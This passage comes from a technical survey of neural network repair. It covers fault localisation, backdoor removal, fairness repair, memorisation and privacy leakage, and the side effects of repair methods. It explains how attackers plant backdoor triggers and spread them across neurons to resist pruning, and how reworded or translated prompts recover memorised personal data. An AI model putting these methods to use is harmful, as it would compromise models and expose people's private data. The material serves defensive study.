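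The second step can give a neuron that hardly affects the loss a higher score than one that affects it more. If G is 0.010, a neuron with a gradient of exactly 0.010 gets a score of zero, while one with a gradient of 0.002 keeps a positive score. Counting neurons in the third step also favours large blocks. The last of ResNet-18's four blocks, for example, has about half of their combined filters.

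For the fourth step, the researchers treat the block as a graph in which each connection can be one of six operations, including two kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling and no connection. At first, every connection computes a weighted mixture of all six. The search alternates between training the operations' weights on one set of data and the mixing proportions on another. It then keeps only the operation with the largest proportion on each connection. That proportion might be as low as 35%, so removing the other operations can change the block's output substantially, and the network needs further training.

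To check the localisation, Qi and colleagues repaired each of the four blocks in two networks on two image datasets. The selected block gave the best result in all four cases. In ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, for example, repairing the selected third block raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.6%, while repairing the first lowered it to 82.1%. Block size cannot explain this, because the fourth block has more weights than the third and did less well. The scores are less informative about the other blocks. In ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the fourth block had 40 of the 50 most suspicious neurons and the third had only four, yet repairing the fourth gave an accuracy of 47.35% and repairing the third gave 47.13%.

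The next table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each method repaired it for one corruption at a time. SENSEI, one of the competing methods, retrains the network on the natural variations of each image that the network handles worst. The accuracies are averages over the 15 corruptions, and the times are for 100 epochs.

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy under corruption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
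| No repair | Nothing | 69.2% | None |
| Arachne | A few weights | 76.9% | 2 h 31 min |
| Apricot | All weights | 77.0% | 3 h 31 min |
| SENSEI | All weights | 73.0% | 48 h 21 min |
| DeepRepair | All weights | 75.6% | 51 h 47 min |
| ArchRepair | One block's structure and weights | 77.8% | 18 h 37 min |

ArchRepair did best on average, but it led Arachne by less than one point and took about seven times as long. It was the best method for eight of the 15 corruptions. When the researchers repaired the network for JPEG compression, its accuracy on compressed images fell from 78.8% to 78.0%. On uncorrupted images, ArchRepair had the highest accuracy in 16 of 24 combinations of network and dataset, fewer than the paper's summary suggests.

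Part of the improvement may come from ordinary training that the original networks lacked. Their ResNet-18 started at 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while this type of network commonly reaches 93% or more. Arachne's large gain also suggests this, because when its designers tested it on mixed CIFAR-10 failures, it introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. A useful control would be to continue training the original network on the same data for the same time.

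Some evidence suggests that structure matters. In a preliminary experiment, changing only the weights of one block raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 85.0% to 85.2%, while the full method reached 88.3%. But the two experiments chose the block in different ways and used different numbers of failures, so the new structure may not explain the whole difference.

### Backdoors: repairing a failure nobody has seen

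An attacker can plant a backdoor in the digit classifier by putting a small mark, the trigger, on some training images and labeling them all "7". The network then learns to classify marked digits as 7s, but its test accuracy looks normal because ordinary test images have no mark.

An engineer who knows the trigger can easily build the failing set by adding the mark to test images of other digits and keeping those that the network now classifies as 7s. Each image and its marked copy differ only in the mark, which gives the localiser an unusually clean comparison. The attack success rate is the share of marked images of other digits that the network classifies as 7s.

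Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 when the mark is present and 0 otherwise, and the weight connecting it to the output for "7" is 2. When the mark is present, the neuron adds 10 to the score for "7", enough to outweigh everything else in the image. Setting that weight to 0 removes the backdoor and leaves the network's behaviour on ordinary images unchanged.

Further training on clean images, by contrast, might never remove the backdoor. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight into the last layer is (pⱼ − tⱼ)aᵢ. Here aᵢ is 0 on every clean image, so the derivative is 0 too, and the loss on clean images doesn't cause gradient descent to change the weight.

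Pruning can find such a neuron even if the engineer doesn't know the trigger. The engineer runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons one by one until accuracy begins to fall, and then retrains briefly to recover the lost accuracy. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into neurons that the network also uses to classify ordinary digits. If twenty of them each add 0.5 to the score for "7", removing one barely weakens the backdoor, but removing all twenty could ruin the network's accuracy. In this case, changing their weights slightly, as CARE and SHARPEN do, is more promising, but this requires examples of the failure, and SHARPEN also requires a clean copy of the network.

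Without such examples, the engineer can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, an optimisation algorithm looks for the smallest patch that makes the network put nearly every clean image in that class. If "7" needs a patch of only 9 pixels and the other nine classes need 80 to 120, "7" is probably the attacker's target, and the engineer can use its patch to build a failing set. This works poorly when the trigger is a faint pattern covering the whole image, because the algorithm looks for small patches. The algorithm may also find a patch that works but differs from the attacker's, and a repair based on it could leave the real trigger working.

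A repaired network can also have a low attack success rate and still misclassify many marked images. Suppose the original network classified 970 of 1,000 marked images as 7s, and the repaired one classifies only 10 as 7s but puts 300 in other wrong classes. The attack success rate has fallen from 97% to 1%, but the network still misclassifies 31% of the marked images. An image should count as repaired only if the network classifies it correctly. To test a repair method, one person should plant the backdoor and another should repair the network without knowing the trigger.

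### Fairness: switching neurons off or changing their weights

Some fairness repairs disable neurons, as IDNN does. NeuFair (2024) searches for a set of neurons to switch off in a trained network. The census network on which Sun and colleagues tested CARE has 139 neurons and so about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible sets, far too many to try. NeuFair instead uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes a small change to the current set and keeps it if the result improves. It sometimes keeps a change that makes the result worse, which helps it escape poor solutions, but it does so less often as the search goes on. According to *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, NeuFair gives statistical guarantees for group fairness, which are weaker than a proof about any one person.

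Neurons that contribute to unfair decisions may also contribute to good ones. Openja and colleagues, in *FairFLRep* (August 2025), therefore keep all the neurons and adjust some of the weights into the last layer. Suppose a network guesses people's gender from photographs. Of five women and five men, it misclassifies three women and one man. FairFLRep then takes these steps:

1. Sort the repair data by group and by whether the network was right.
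2. Measure the imbalance. The error rates are 60% for women and 20% for men, so W₁ = 60/20 = 3. The rates of correct answers are 40% and 80%, so W₂ = 80/40 = 2.
3. Calculate the gradient and the forward impact of each weight for every group, as Arachne does, and combine them in a score.
4. Keep the weights on the Pareto front of the gradient and forward-impact scores.
5. Search for new values of these weights with a particle swarm of 100 candidates, for at most 100 rounds.

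The score in the third step is

score = W₁ × g(women, wrong) / (1 + g(men, wrong)) − W₂ × g(women, right) / (1 + g(men, right))

where g is either the gradient or the forward impact. If the four values of g are 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25 in the order shown, the score is 1.2 − 0.32 = 0.88. A weight scores highly if it matters to the network's mistakes on women and matters little to its correct answers on them. The formula changes when the protected attribute is not the thing being predicted, for instance when a network predicts gender and the concern is race. FairFLRep then compares the groups within each class.

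The search in the last step minimises the fairness measure the engineer chose. For each candidate, it rechecks which group is worse off, since a repair that overshoots can leave the other group worse off.

### What FairFLRep improved, and what it cost

The researchers tested FairFLRep on four sets of face photographs (FairFace, UTKFace, LFW and CelebA), using LeNet-5 and the larger VGG16 to predict gender. They also used four tables of personal data: Student (exam results), COMPAS (reoffending), Adult (income) and MEPS (use of medical care). They ran every repair 30 times.

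Each of the 21 experiments used four fairness measures, giving 84 comparisons with each rival. Two measures compare how often each group receives the favourable decision, one as a difference and the other as a ratio. The third compares the groups' true positive rates, the share of qualified people the network accepts. The fourth compares their false positive rates, the share of unqualified people it accepts.

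FairArachne, one of the rivals, combines Arachne's localisation with FairFLRep's repair. LIMI retrains the network on artificial examples of discrimination, and the researchers could test it in only 24 comparisons. Some totals in the paper do not match its detailed results, so the table is based on those. Each cell shows how often FairFLRep was better, not clearly different, and worse, in that order.

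| Rival | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 78 / 3 / 3 | 20 / 18 / 46 |
| FairArachne | 36 / 43 / 5 | 22 / 46 / 16 |
| LIMI | 23 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 22 |

FairFLRep clearly improves fairness more than Arachne and LIMI, but it usually gives lower accuracy. This is unsurprising, because its final search contains no term for accuracy. Given these results, the abstract's claim that FairFLRep preserves accuracy is overstated.

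The comparison with FairArachne isolates the effect of localisation, since both methods use the same repair. Considering fairness when choosing the weights helped in 36 cases, hurt in 5 and made no clear difference in the other 43. Openja and colleagues also tried D* scores with the same repair, and FairFLRep was fairer in 53 of those 84 comparisons and less fair in 10. Fairness-aware localisation is therefore useful, although the final search can often make up for a worse choice of weights. The study has no control with randomly chosen weights, so it doesn't show how much a ranking helps compared with no ranking.

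Repairing the last layer was usually enough for LeNet-5. For VGG16, repairing a deeper layer gave slightly fairer results on some measures in UTKFace and FairFace.

A fairness repair can also narrow the gap between groups by making the better-treated group worse off. One VGG16 network repaired with FairFLRep correctly classified 70% of women and 72% of men. If the old figures had been, say, 72% and 90%, the gap would have almost closed, but accuracy would have fallen for both groups. At the extreme, a network that rejects every applicant has no gap in acceptance rates. The engineer should report each group's accuracy before and after the repair as well as the gap.

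### Why one fairness measure can worsen another

Suppose a network shortlists job applicants from two groups of 100 people. Group A has 60 qualified applicants and group B has 30. An engineer repairs the network so that it shortlists the same number from each group.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted from A / B | 58 / 34 | 46 / 46 |
| Gap in shortlisting rates | 24 points | 0 points |
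| Qualified applicants shortlisted, A / B | 90% / 90% | 75% / 100% |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted, A / B | 10% / 10% | 2.5% / 22.9% |
| Average absolute odds difference | 0 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% |

The repair removes the gap in shortlisting rates, but qualified people in group A are now less likely to be shortlisted than qualified people in group B. The engineer may still have good reason to make the repair. Under US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines, the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's, and the original network's ratio is 34/58, or 59%.

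A better search could not avoid the conflict. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, then

shortlisting rate = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

gap = (q_A − q_B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The gap is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or if the network shortlists qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless. (The qualifications on record may themselves reflect past discrimination, which is one argument for equalising the shortlisting rates anyway.)

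In the experiments with FairFLRep, the choice of measure mattered most on the tables of personal data. There, networks repaired for equal true positive rates were compared with networks repaired for each of the other three measures. On those other measures, the networks repaired for equal true positive rates did worse in 11 of 21 comparisons and better in only one. On the face photographs with race or age as the protected attribute, repairing for equal true positive rates often narrowed the gap in favourable decisions as well, though it sometimes reduced accuracy. The formula may explain the difference, because the share of women is probably similar among the black and white people in a photo collection, whereas recorded reoffending rates in COMPAS differ between racial groups. An engineer should therefore choose the measure before the repair and report the others afterwards.

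### ProF: guaranteeing the same decision for similar people

Individual fairness is easier to guarantee because it concerns the network's decisions about one person and everyone similar to them. The failing set contains people for whom the network's decision would change if they had, say, a different sex or race. Most earlier repairs use sampled pairs of such people, so an unsampled pair may still be treated unfairly. ProF, the method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, covers the whole set of similar people at once. The engineer can also include people in this set who differ slightly in other attributes, such as by a few years of age.

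ProF uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. The paper illustrates it with a network that accepts a person if y is at least 0:

y = 1 − 0.1(h₁ + h₂), h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

The protected attribute x₁ runs from 0 to 8, and x₂ may vary from −1 to 1. A person at (4, 0) has a score of 0.2, so the network accepts them, but it rejects a similar person at (8, 1), whose score is −0.6. To bound the score for everyone in the set, ProF first computes that each ReLU's input is between −6 and 14. Both h₁ and h₂ are therefore at most 14, so the score y is at least 1 − 2.8 = −1.8.

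This bound is correct but pessimistic, because h₁ reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ only when x₂ is −1. The true minimum is −0.6. An engineer who used this bound to repair the network by adding a constant to y would add 1.8, three times as much as necessary.

ProF therefore also keeps the bounds as formulas. A ReLU whose input z lies between −6 and 14 outputs at most 0.7(z + 6). Adding the two formulas cancels the x₂ terms and gives a lower bound of −0.96 for y, so a constant of 0.96 would be enough.

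The repair has two stages. First, gradient descent narrows the intervals in the last hidden layer, so that similar people produce similar activations, while an ordinary loss on some training data protects accuracy. This stage doesn't guarantee that similar people get the same decision. In the second stage, a solver finds changes to the last layer that provably give everyone in each set the same decision. It uses the duality technique from linear programming that turns a bound over a whole region into a few constraints.

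The guarantee covers only the people in the repair set and those similar to them. For everyone else, the evidence of improvement comes from experiments. On average, ProF reduced unfairness by 95.93% on the full datasets and by 93.16% over the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best competing method. If 10% of people in a dataset had received unfair decisions, ProF's average reduction would leave about 0.4%, and the competing method's would leave about 2.9%. ProF's reduction was still around 90% with several protected attributes or with small differences in other attributes. ProF has so far handled only yes-or-no decisions.

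A network can get a perfect score for individual fairness and still discriminate, because it can use a person's postcode as a stand-in for race. The test changes the person's race but not their postcode, so the decision stays the same and the network passes.

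## Repairing privacy failures

A language model can violate someone's privacy by correctly predicting its training text, for example by completing "You can reach me at" with a real person's phone number. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 483 pieces of personal information from training data, gave models the words that preceded each one, and checked whether the most likely continuation reproduced it exactly. Pythia-6.9b, which has 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of them. The smallest model in the same family, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7%.

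A model can also leak private information without reproducing its training data. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker who sees a diagnostic network assign a probability of 0.999 to its prediction for a scan may guess that the patient was in the training set. If the hospital trained the network only on cancer patients, a correct guess reveals that the patient had cancer.

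The idea of a fault fits these failures poorly because the repair has no correct output to aim for. If a model misreads a 4, the engineer knows the output should be 4, but no phone number is the right replacement for a memorised one. Making the memorised number extremely unlikely could also expose it, because an attacker who compares many numbers could notice that the model avoids that one. The engineer wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the record, but usually has no model trained without the record to compare it with.

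### Whether memorisation sits in particular layers or neurons

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested earlier studies' claim that memorisation occurs in the last few layers. They gave 10% of a training set random wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. After training a network on this set, they reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained that layer alone on the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had not seen those images since its reset. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels.

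For each image, they then switched off the individual neuron (or convolutional channel) that mattered most to that image and least to others, and repeated this until the predicted class changed. Changing the prediction took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were scattered over many layers.

This doesn't prove that about five neurons store each mislabelled image. A cat labelled "truck" still looks like a cat, so what the network has learned about cats works against the memorised label. Switching off a few neurons may be enough to change the network's prediction, wherever the memory is stored.

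Maini and colleagues have better evidence that a developer can confine memorisation to certain neurons by planning for it before training. In their example-tied dropout, some neurons are always active during training, and others are active only for particular images. After training, the developer switches off the second group. On CIFAR-10, switching them off cut the share of mislabelled training images for which the network reproduced the wrong label from 99.3% to 3.1%, and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because the network misclassified unusual or ambiguous images. The method does not work on a network already trained in the ordinary way.

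### Editing "privacy neurons"

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, tried to remove private data from a finished language model. They trained BERT-base, a small transformer, on emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had made public. DEPN scores each neuron in the feed-forward layers by raising its activation from 0 to its normal value β in 20 steps and adding up the gradients:

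score = (β / 20) × Σ ∂P/∂a, at a = β/20, 2β/20, …, β

The sum approximates how much P, the probability of the private text, would fall if the neuron's activation were 0, so it can reflect large changes that a single gradient would not. DEPN then picks the highest-scoring neurons for each private text and zeroes the activations of those picked most often.

For phone numbers, the researchers measured exposure:

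exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the true one)

The rank is the number's position when all the possibilities are sorted from most to least probable under the model. If the true number ranks 16th out of a million possibilities, its exposure is about 15.9, and an attacker guessing in that order needs 16 guesses. A random rank gives an average exposure of about 1.4.

The table shows the results for 20 memorised numbers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts other emails. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely words.

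| Model | Exposure | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the emails | 1.58 | 25.23 |
| Trained on the emails | 15.74 | 3.07 |
| 200 neurons off, chosen by DEPN | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| 200 neurons off, chosen at random | 12.48 | 3.07 |
| Differentially private training | 3.12 | 5.43 |

DEPN lowered exposure by about 6, so an attacker who needed 16 guesses would now need about 1,000. That is real progress, but a computer can make 1,000 guesses almost instantly. The edited model is also still much closer to the leaky model than to the model that was never trained on the emails.

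Editing random neurons achieved about half of DEPN's reduction. This may be partly because the researchers chose numbers with an exposure above 15, which ranked so near the top that almost any disturbance would push them down. DEPN's ranking of neurons helps, but less than the drop in exposure from 15.74 to 9.78 suggests. (The paper gives the starting exposure as 15.54 in the comparison with random neurons and 15.74 elsewhere.)

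The method also works less well on larger amounts of data. With 1,000 private items, DEPN switched off 2,000 neurons and lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity rose to 3.81.

### Testing localisation on planted text

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, measured localisation directly by making models memorise sentences in known neurons. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% of the weight vectors in the feed-forward layers, each belonging to one neuron, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested how well localisation methods could find those neurons.

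Hard Concrete, the best method overall, learns an on/off switch for every neuron, keeping as few on as possible while the model can still reproduce the sentence. When it selected as many neurons as the researchers had planted, it found 46% to 56% of the planted neurons in four language models. Integrated gradients, the technique behind DEPN, found 14% to 54%, and random selection found 0.1%.

Planted memories may be easier to find than natural ones, because ordinary training can spread the memory of a text across all the weights. Chang and colleagues therefore also tried switching off neurons to delete texts that models had memorised in their original training. The table below shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they switched off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

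| Neurons chosen by | Target text | Other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Random choice | −0.2 | −0.2 |

All the methods did far better than chance, but none removed a text without affecting others. In GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons selected for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Either the method selected the wrong neurons, or the model uses the same neurons for many addresses. If the second explanation is right, even perfect localisation could not delete one address without harming the others. As Hase and colleagues found for facts, successfully changing a model's output need not reveal where the model stores the information.

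Later work has not settled which layers matter for memorisation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reports that some studies link memorised text to the lower layers, while another reduced memorisation by switching off attention in the highest ones. These results may be compatible, because a long passage has many words that can each prompt the next part, and the model may need several layers to recite it.

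### Image generators: a few neurons, or the whole model?

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. A text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt, guides each step. Different noise normally leads to different images, but for some prompts, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces the same training image every time.

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) locates memorisation using the fact that the first denoising step varies less with the initial noise when the prompt is memorised. The method searches the value layers of cross-attention, where information from the prompt enters the image, for neurons whose activation on the memorised prompt is far from their usual range. It switches these neurons off until the first denoising step varies normally with the noise, then switches them back on one at a time and keeps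 off only those that must stay off to prevent the copying.

For images that the model copied exactly, NeMo found a median of four neurons per image, and just one in 28 cases. Switching these neurons off reduced the similarity between the generated and training images from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. Image quality on other prompts hardly changed, even with 750 neurons off.

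The random control is convincing, but it tests only the original prompt. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggested that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Finding DoRI*. They kept the pruned model's weights fixed and adjusted the text embedding by gradient descent for 50 steps to make the model reproduce the image.

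Before repair, the model reproduced 98% of the memorised images from their prompts. After repair with NeMo, it reproduced 20% from the prompts but 99% from the adjusted embeddings. After repair with Wanda, which prunes individual weights, it reproduced 0% from the prompts but 72% from the adjusted embeddings.

An embedding contains tens of thousands of numbers, so enough optimisation could make the model produce almost any picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this on images the model had not memorised. Fifty steps reproduced almost none of them, and reliable copying took more than 500. The memorised images were therefore still in the pruned model. However, the search needs the image itself as its target, so it can be used to audit a repair, but an attacker could not use it directly to discover an unknown picture.

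The paper also argues that memorisation is not local at all. From 100 random starting points, the search found 100 widely separated embeddings that all produced the same image. Their activations differed about as much as those of different memorised images, and Wanda selected quite different weights for different embeddings. These results are strong evidence against a small set of responsible weights in the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, but weaker evidence against local storage anywhere in the network, because many different triggers could still lead to the same few weights later in the network.

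Changing the whole model did work. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for embeddings that made the model reproduce a memorised image, then trained it to produce similar but different images from those embeddings. The share of images that the search could recover fell to 2%, with no loss of image quality. But they tested the repair with the same kind of search they had used in training, so a different attack might recover more.

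Stable Diffusion v1.4 is the only image generator with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts. A smaller test on version 2.0 gave similar results. Before releasing a generator of synthetic scans, a hospital would have to find out which patients' scans the generator has memorised, for example by comparing many generated scans with the training set.

### Unlearning and differentially private training

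Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if certain records had never been in its training data. The surest way is to retrain the model without them. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by training 20 models on 20 parts of the data and combining their predictions, because deleting a record then means retraining only the model that learned from it. However, each model learns from less data, and the developer has to set this up in advance.

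Approximate unlearning continues training the existing model, typically by raising the loss on the records to forget and keeping it low on other records. It can change every weight, so it doesn't depend on finding the right neurons, but it may hide data instead of removing it. SISS, an unlearning method for image generators, left 39% of the memorised images recoverable in tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues.

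Some unlearning methods use localisation to limit the damage they cause. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes CLUE, which sorts a language model's components into those to change, those to protect and those that serve both purposes. The paper criticises methods that locate components only once, before training changes the model. IRepair's experiments on toxic text raised the same problem.

Differentially private training limits leakage in advance. At each step, the training program shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds random noise to the total. If two datasets D and D′ differ in one record, then for any set S of possible models,

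P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a person's number if that person's record were not in the data. Ignoring δ, including the record can raise that chance to at most 0.3% when ε is 8, and to less than three in a million when ε is 1. For membership inference, the attacker's advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 when ε is 1 but 0.999 when ε is 8. Training with ε = 8 can therefore protect a random secret quite well but guarantees almost no protection against an attacker trying to learn who was in the training set.

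The guarantee also covers one record at a time. If a phone number appears in ten emails and each email counts as a record, the ε for that phone number is ten times as large.

In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on language models trained on court cases. They generated 10,000 texts from each model and measured recall, the share of the names, places and national or ethnic groups in the training data that appeared in those texts. Their own method, PATCH, edits connections between attention heads instead of neurons. It compares the model's behaviour on real text and on copies with a name or place replaced, finds the connections that matter most for all the types of personal data, and sets them to zero or to their average value.

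In GPT2-Medium, PATCH lowered recall from 8.5% to 1.2% and raised perplexity from about 9 to 10. APNEAP, a later neuron-editing method that builds on DEPN, kept perplexity as low as PATCH did but reduced recall by only about 1% to 3% across the models. Differentially private training with ε = 8 reduced recall to below 6% in every model, but perplexity was 1.5 to 7.9 times as high. In GPT2-Small, it reduced recall to 2.0%, and adding PATCH lowered this to less than 0.5%.

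These recall figures probably underestimate what a determined attacker could recover, because the model generated every text from an empty prompt. Someone who already knows part of a court case could prompt the model with it. Hughes and colleagues also warn that PATCH uses the private data to choose its connections, which the ε from training doesn't account for. An engineer who needs the formal guarantee should choose the connections using other data.

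For a developer who has not yet trained the model, removing personal data and training with differential privacy make more sense than planning to edit neurons later. Editing is useful when someone discovers a leak after release and retraining would take too long. DEPN took 2.4% of the original training time to treat 20 phone numbers, while training with differential privacy took 181%.

### How deleted data can come back

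The simplest way to get around an edit is to reword the prompt. In DEPN's training data, the phone numbers followed the words "Contact me at". Editing lowered exposure for that prompt from 12.52 to 9.77, which makes an attacker's search nearly seven times as long. For "You can call me at", exposure fell only from 13.04 to 12.84, which makes the search about 15% longer. This difference suggests that DEPN mainly weakened the link between one phrase and the numbers, although Wu and colleagues take the fall in exposure across all six prompts as a sign of robustness.

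Rewording also makes extraction harder in unedited models. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) found that paraphrased English prompts usually recovered less personal data than the original wording, but two to three times as much as paraphrases in another language. A test should therefore use the same paraphrases before and after the repair. Otherwise, an engineer might credit the repair with a drop in leakage caused by the new wording.

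Further training can also restore deleted data. Suppose an engineer removes an address by setting the outgoing weights of a few neurons to 0. The neurons still respond to the prompt, so these weights still have a gradient. If the model uses the same neurons for other addresses, training on those addresses may raise the weights again and bring back the deleted address. A customer who fine-tunes the model on new records could cause this by accident.

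To check whether the data have gone, an engineer can take these steps:

1. Find a baseline, ideally a model trained without the private records. If there is none, use similar records that the model never saw. Some items are easy to guess, such as an email address made from a name and a company.
2. Try the original prompts, paraphrases and translations, and generate many answers to each.
3. If attackers will have the weights, optimise the embeddings too, with the same number of steps for private and unseen records.
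4. Fine-tune the repaired model and the baseline on related data that leaves out the private records, and repeat the tests at intervals. If the private records return sooner or more often in the repaired model, it had kept traces of them.
5. Repeat the membership inference attack, and test for kinds of private data that the repair did not target.

The last step matters because repairing one leak can worsen another. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which editing neurons to protect one type of personal data made models leak more of other types. Their own analysis suggests that this happens because the circuits for different types overlap. In GPT2-Small, the circuits for names and for race shared only 48% of the connections between attention heads but 88% of the heads themselves, so switching off a head for one type also disturbs the other.

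Measuring only recall can also hide a privacy risk. In GPT2-Large, PATCH combined with private training reduced recall to about 1%, but about 80% of the personal data the model still produced was genuine, so an attacker could trust most of it.

### When other repairs change what a model leaks

Repairs for accuracy, robustness or fairness can also affect privacy. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, switching off the memorisation neurons reduced the advantage of the crudest membership attack from 0.21 to 0.08 for correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. This advantage is the training accuracy minus the test accuracy. A change that makes a network rely less on individual examples can therefore improve both accuracy and privacy.

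Repairs that repeat a few examples many times may weaken privacy. In the Enron model, phone numbers that appeared at least ten times in the training data had an average exposure of 23.15, compared with 8.90 for rarer ones, a difference that makes an attacker's search roughly 20,000 times shorter. HUDD, which copies images from small clusters, and fairness repairs that copy examples from a small group may carry the same risk. The people whose images the engineer copies are the most likely to lose privacy, although the phone numbers are not direct evidence about photographs.

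Adversarial training can create a privacy leak that accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal. Suppose an adversarially trained network correctly classifies 98% of its training images and 86% of its test images, so the crude attack has an advantage of 0.12. After small adversarial changes to the images, the network classifies 90% of the training images correctly but only 50% of the test images. An attacker who makes those changes and guesses "member" whenever the answer stays correct has an advantage of 0.40. The engineer should therefore run membership inference on both original and altered images after a robustness repair. After a fairness repair, the engineer should calculate the attack's advantage separately for each group, because an overall average could hide a large increase for the smallest group.

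## Checking what the repair broke and estimating reliability again

Fear of side effects is one of the two reasons practitioners give for avoiding repair methods. Most designers have measured only a few of the possible effects of their own method. A study by You and colleagues compared 16 methods under the same conditions, measuring accuracy, repair rate, regressions, robustness and fairness, but not privacy.

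### Sixteen methods on five networks

The five networks were LeNet5 for the MNIST digits, FaceNet for the UTKFace photographs (two classes), VGG16 for CIFAR-10, ResNet18 for CIFAR-10S (a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and greyscale images) and DenseNet121 for ImageNet. You et al. ran each method three times and mostly kept its designers' default settings.

Of the 80 combinations of method and network, 63 produced a usable result. In 12, the method crashed or did not fit the network. For instance, REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row. In the other five, the repair cut accuracy by more than 10%, so the researchers excluded the result as corrupted.

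| What the method changes | Usable cases | Average repair rate | Average change in accuracy | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (6 methods) | 25 of 30 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons or weights (8 methods) | 32 of 40 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers (2 methods) | 6 of 10 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

Changes in accuracy are relative to the accuracy before repair. Repair corrected more than 5% of the failures without reducing accuracy in only 11 of the 63 cases, and ten of those used methods that change the whole model.

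The averages make the whole-model methods look better than they are, because these methods produced all five corrupted cases, three from Editable Training and one each from Apricot and HybridRepair. An engineer would notice and discard such a result immediately, but would still have lost the computing time. Editable Training took 78 hours even on the digits, where it worked.

Methods that look for faulty neurons therefore did worse on average than methods that don't. This is further evidence that repair doesn't always depend on localisation. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of localisation, because the whole-model methods also change far more weights and several train on extra images.

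### Counting corrections and regressions

Apricot's repair of the digit classifier is the study's best result on a small network. The old network fails on 105 of the 5,000 test images. A repair rate of 70% gains about 74 images, and a negative flip rate of 0.39% loses about 20, so the net gain is 54 images, or about 1.1 percentage points. (The reported gain is slightly larger and fits a repair rate of 73.97%. The paper attaches that figure to robustness in one place, apparently by mistake.)

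The repaired network fails on 51 images, and 20 of these failures are new. Someone who knew where the old network failed would not expect about two in five of the repaired network's mistakes.

Most of the other results are less favourable. The next table converts published rates into numbers of test images.

| Method and data | Test images | Corrected | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot, MNIST | 5,000 | 78 | 20 |
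| Apricot, CIFAR-10S | 10,000 | 90 | 133 |
| Editable Training, CIFAR-10S | 10,000 | 1,257 | 1,239 |
| I-REPAIR, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 135 | 368 |
| Arachne, MNIST | 5,000 | 13 | 21 |
| Arachne, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 37 | 38 |
| Arachne, ImageNet | 25,000 | 24 | 28 |

Editable Training left accuracy on CIFAR-10S at about 65.5%, but a quarter of the images switched from being classified correctly to incorrectly or the reverse. Comparing only the accuracies before and after the repair would miss these changes.

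For each image it corrected, I-REPAIR made the networks fail on nearly three that they had previously handled correctly, although its designers had reported that it lost much less accuracy than rival methods. You et al. attribute this to its aggressive weight changes, which overfit the failing images. The default settings, which suited the original experiments, may also have been a poor fit for these networks.

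A low negative flip rate means little without the repair rate. GenMuNN, which mutates suspicious weights, caused no new misclassifications on four of the five data sets, but it also corrected none there. GenMuNN, VERE and FSGMix are the only methods that never reduced accuracy. VERE ran on just one data set, so FSGMix, which retrains on altered copies of the training images, is the only method that made real changes to all five networks without lowering the accuracy of any.

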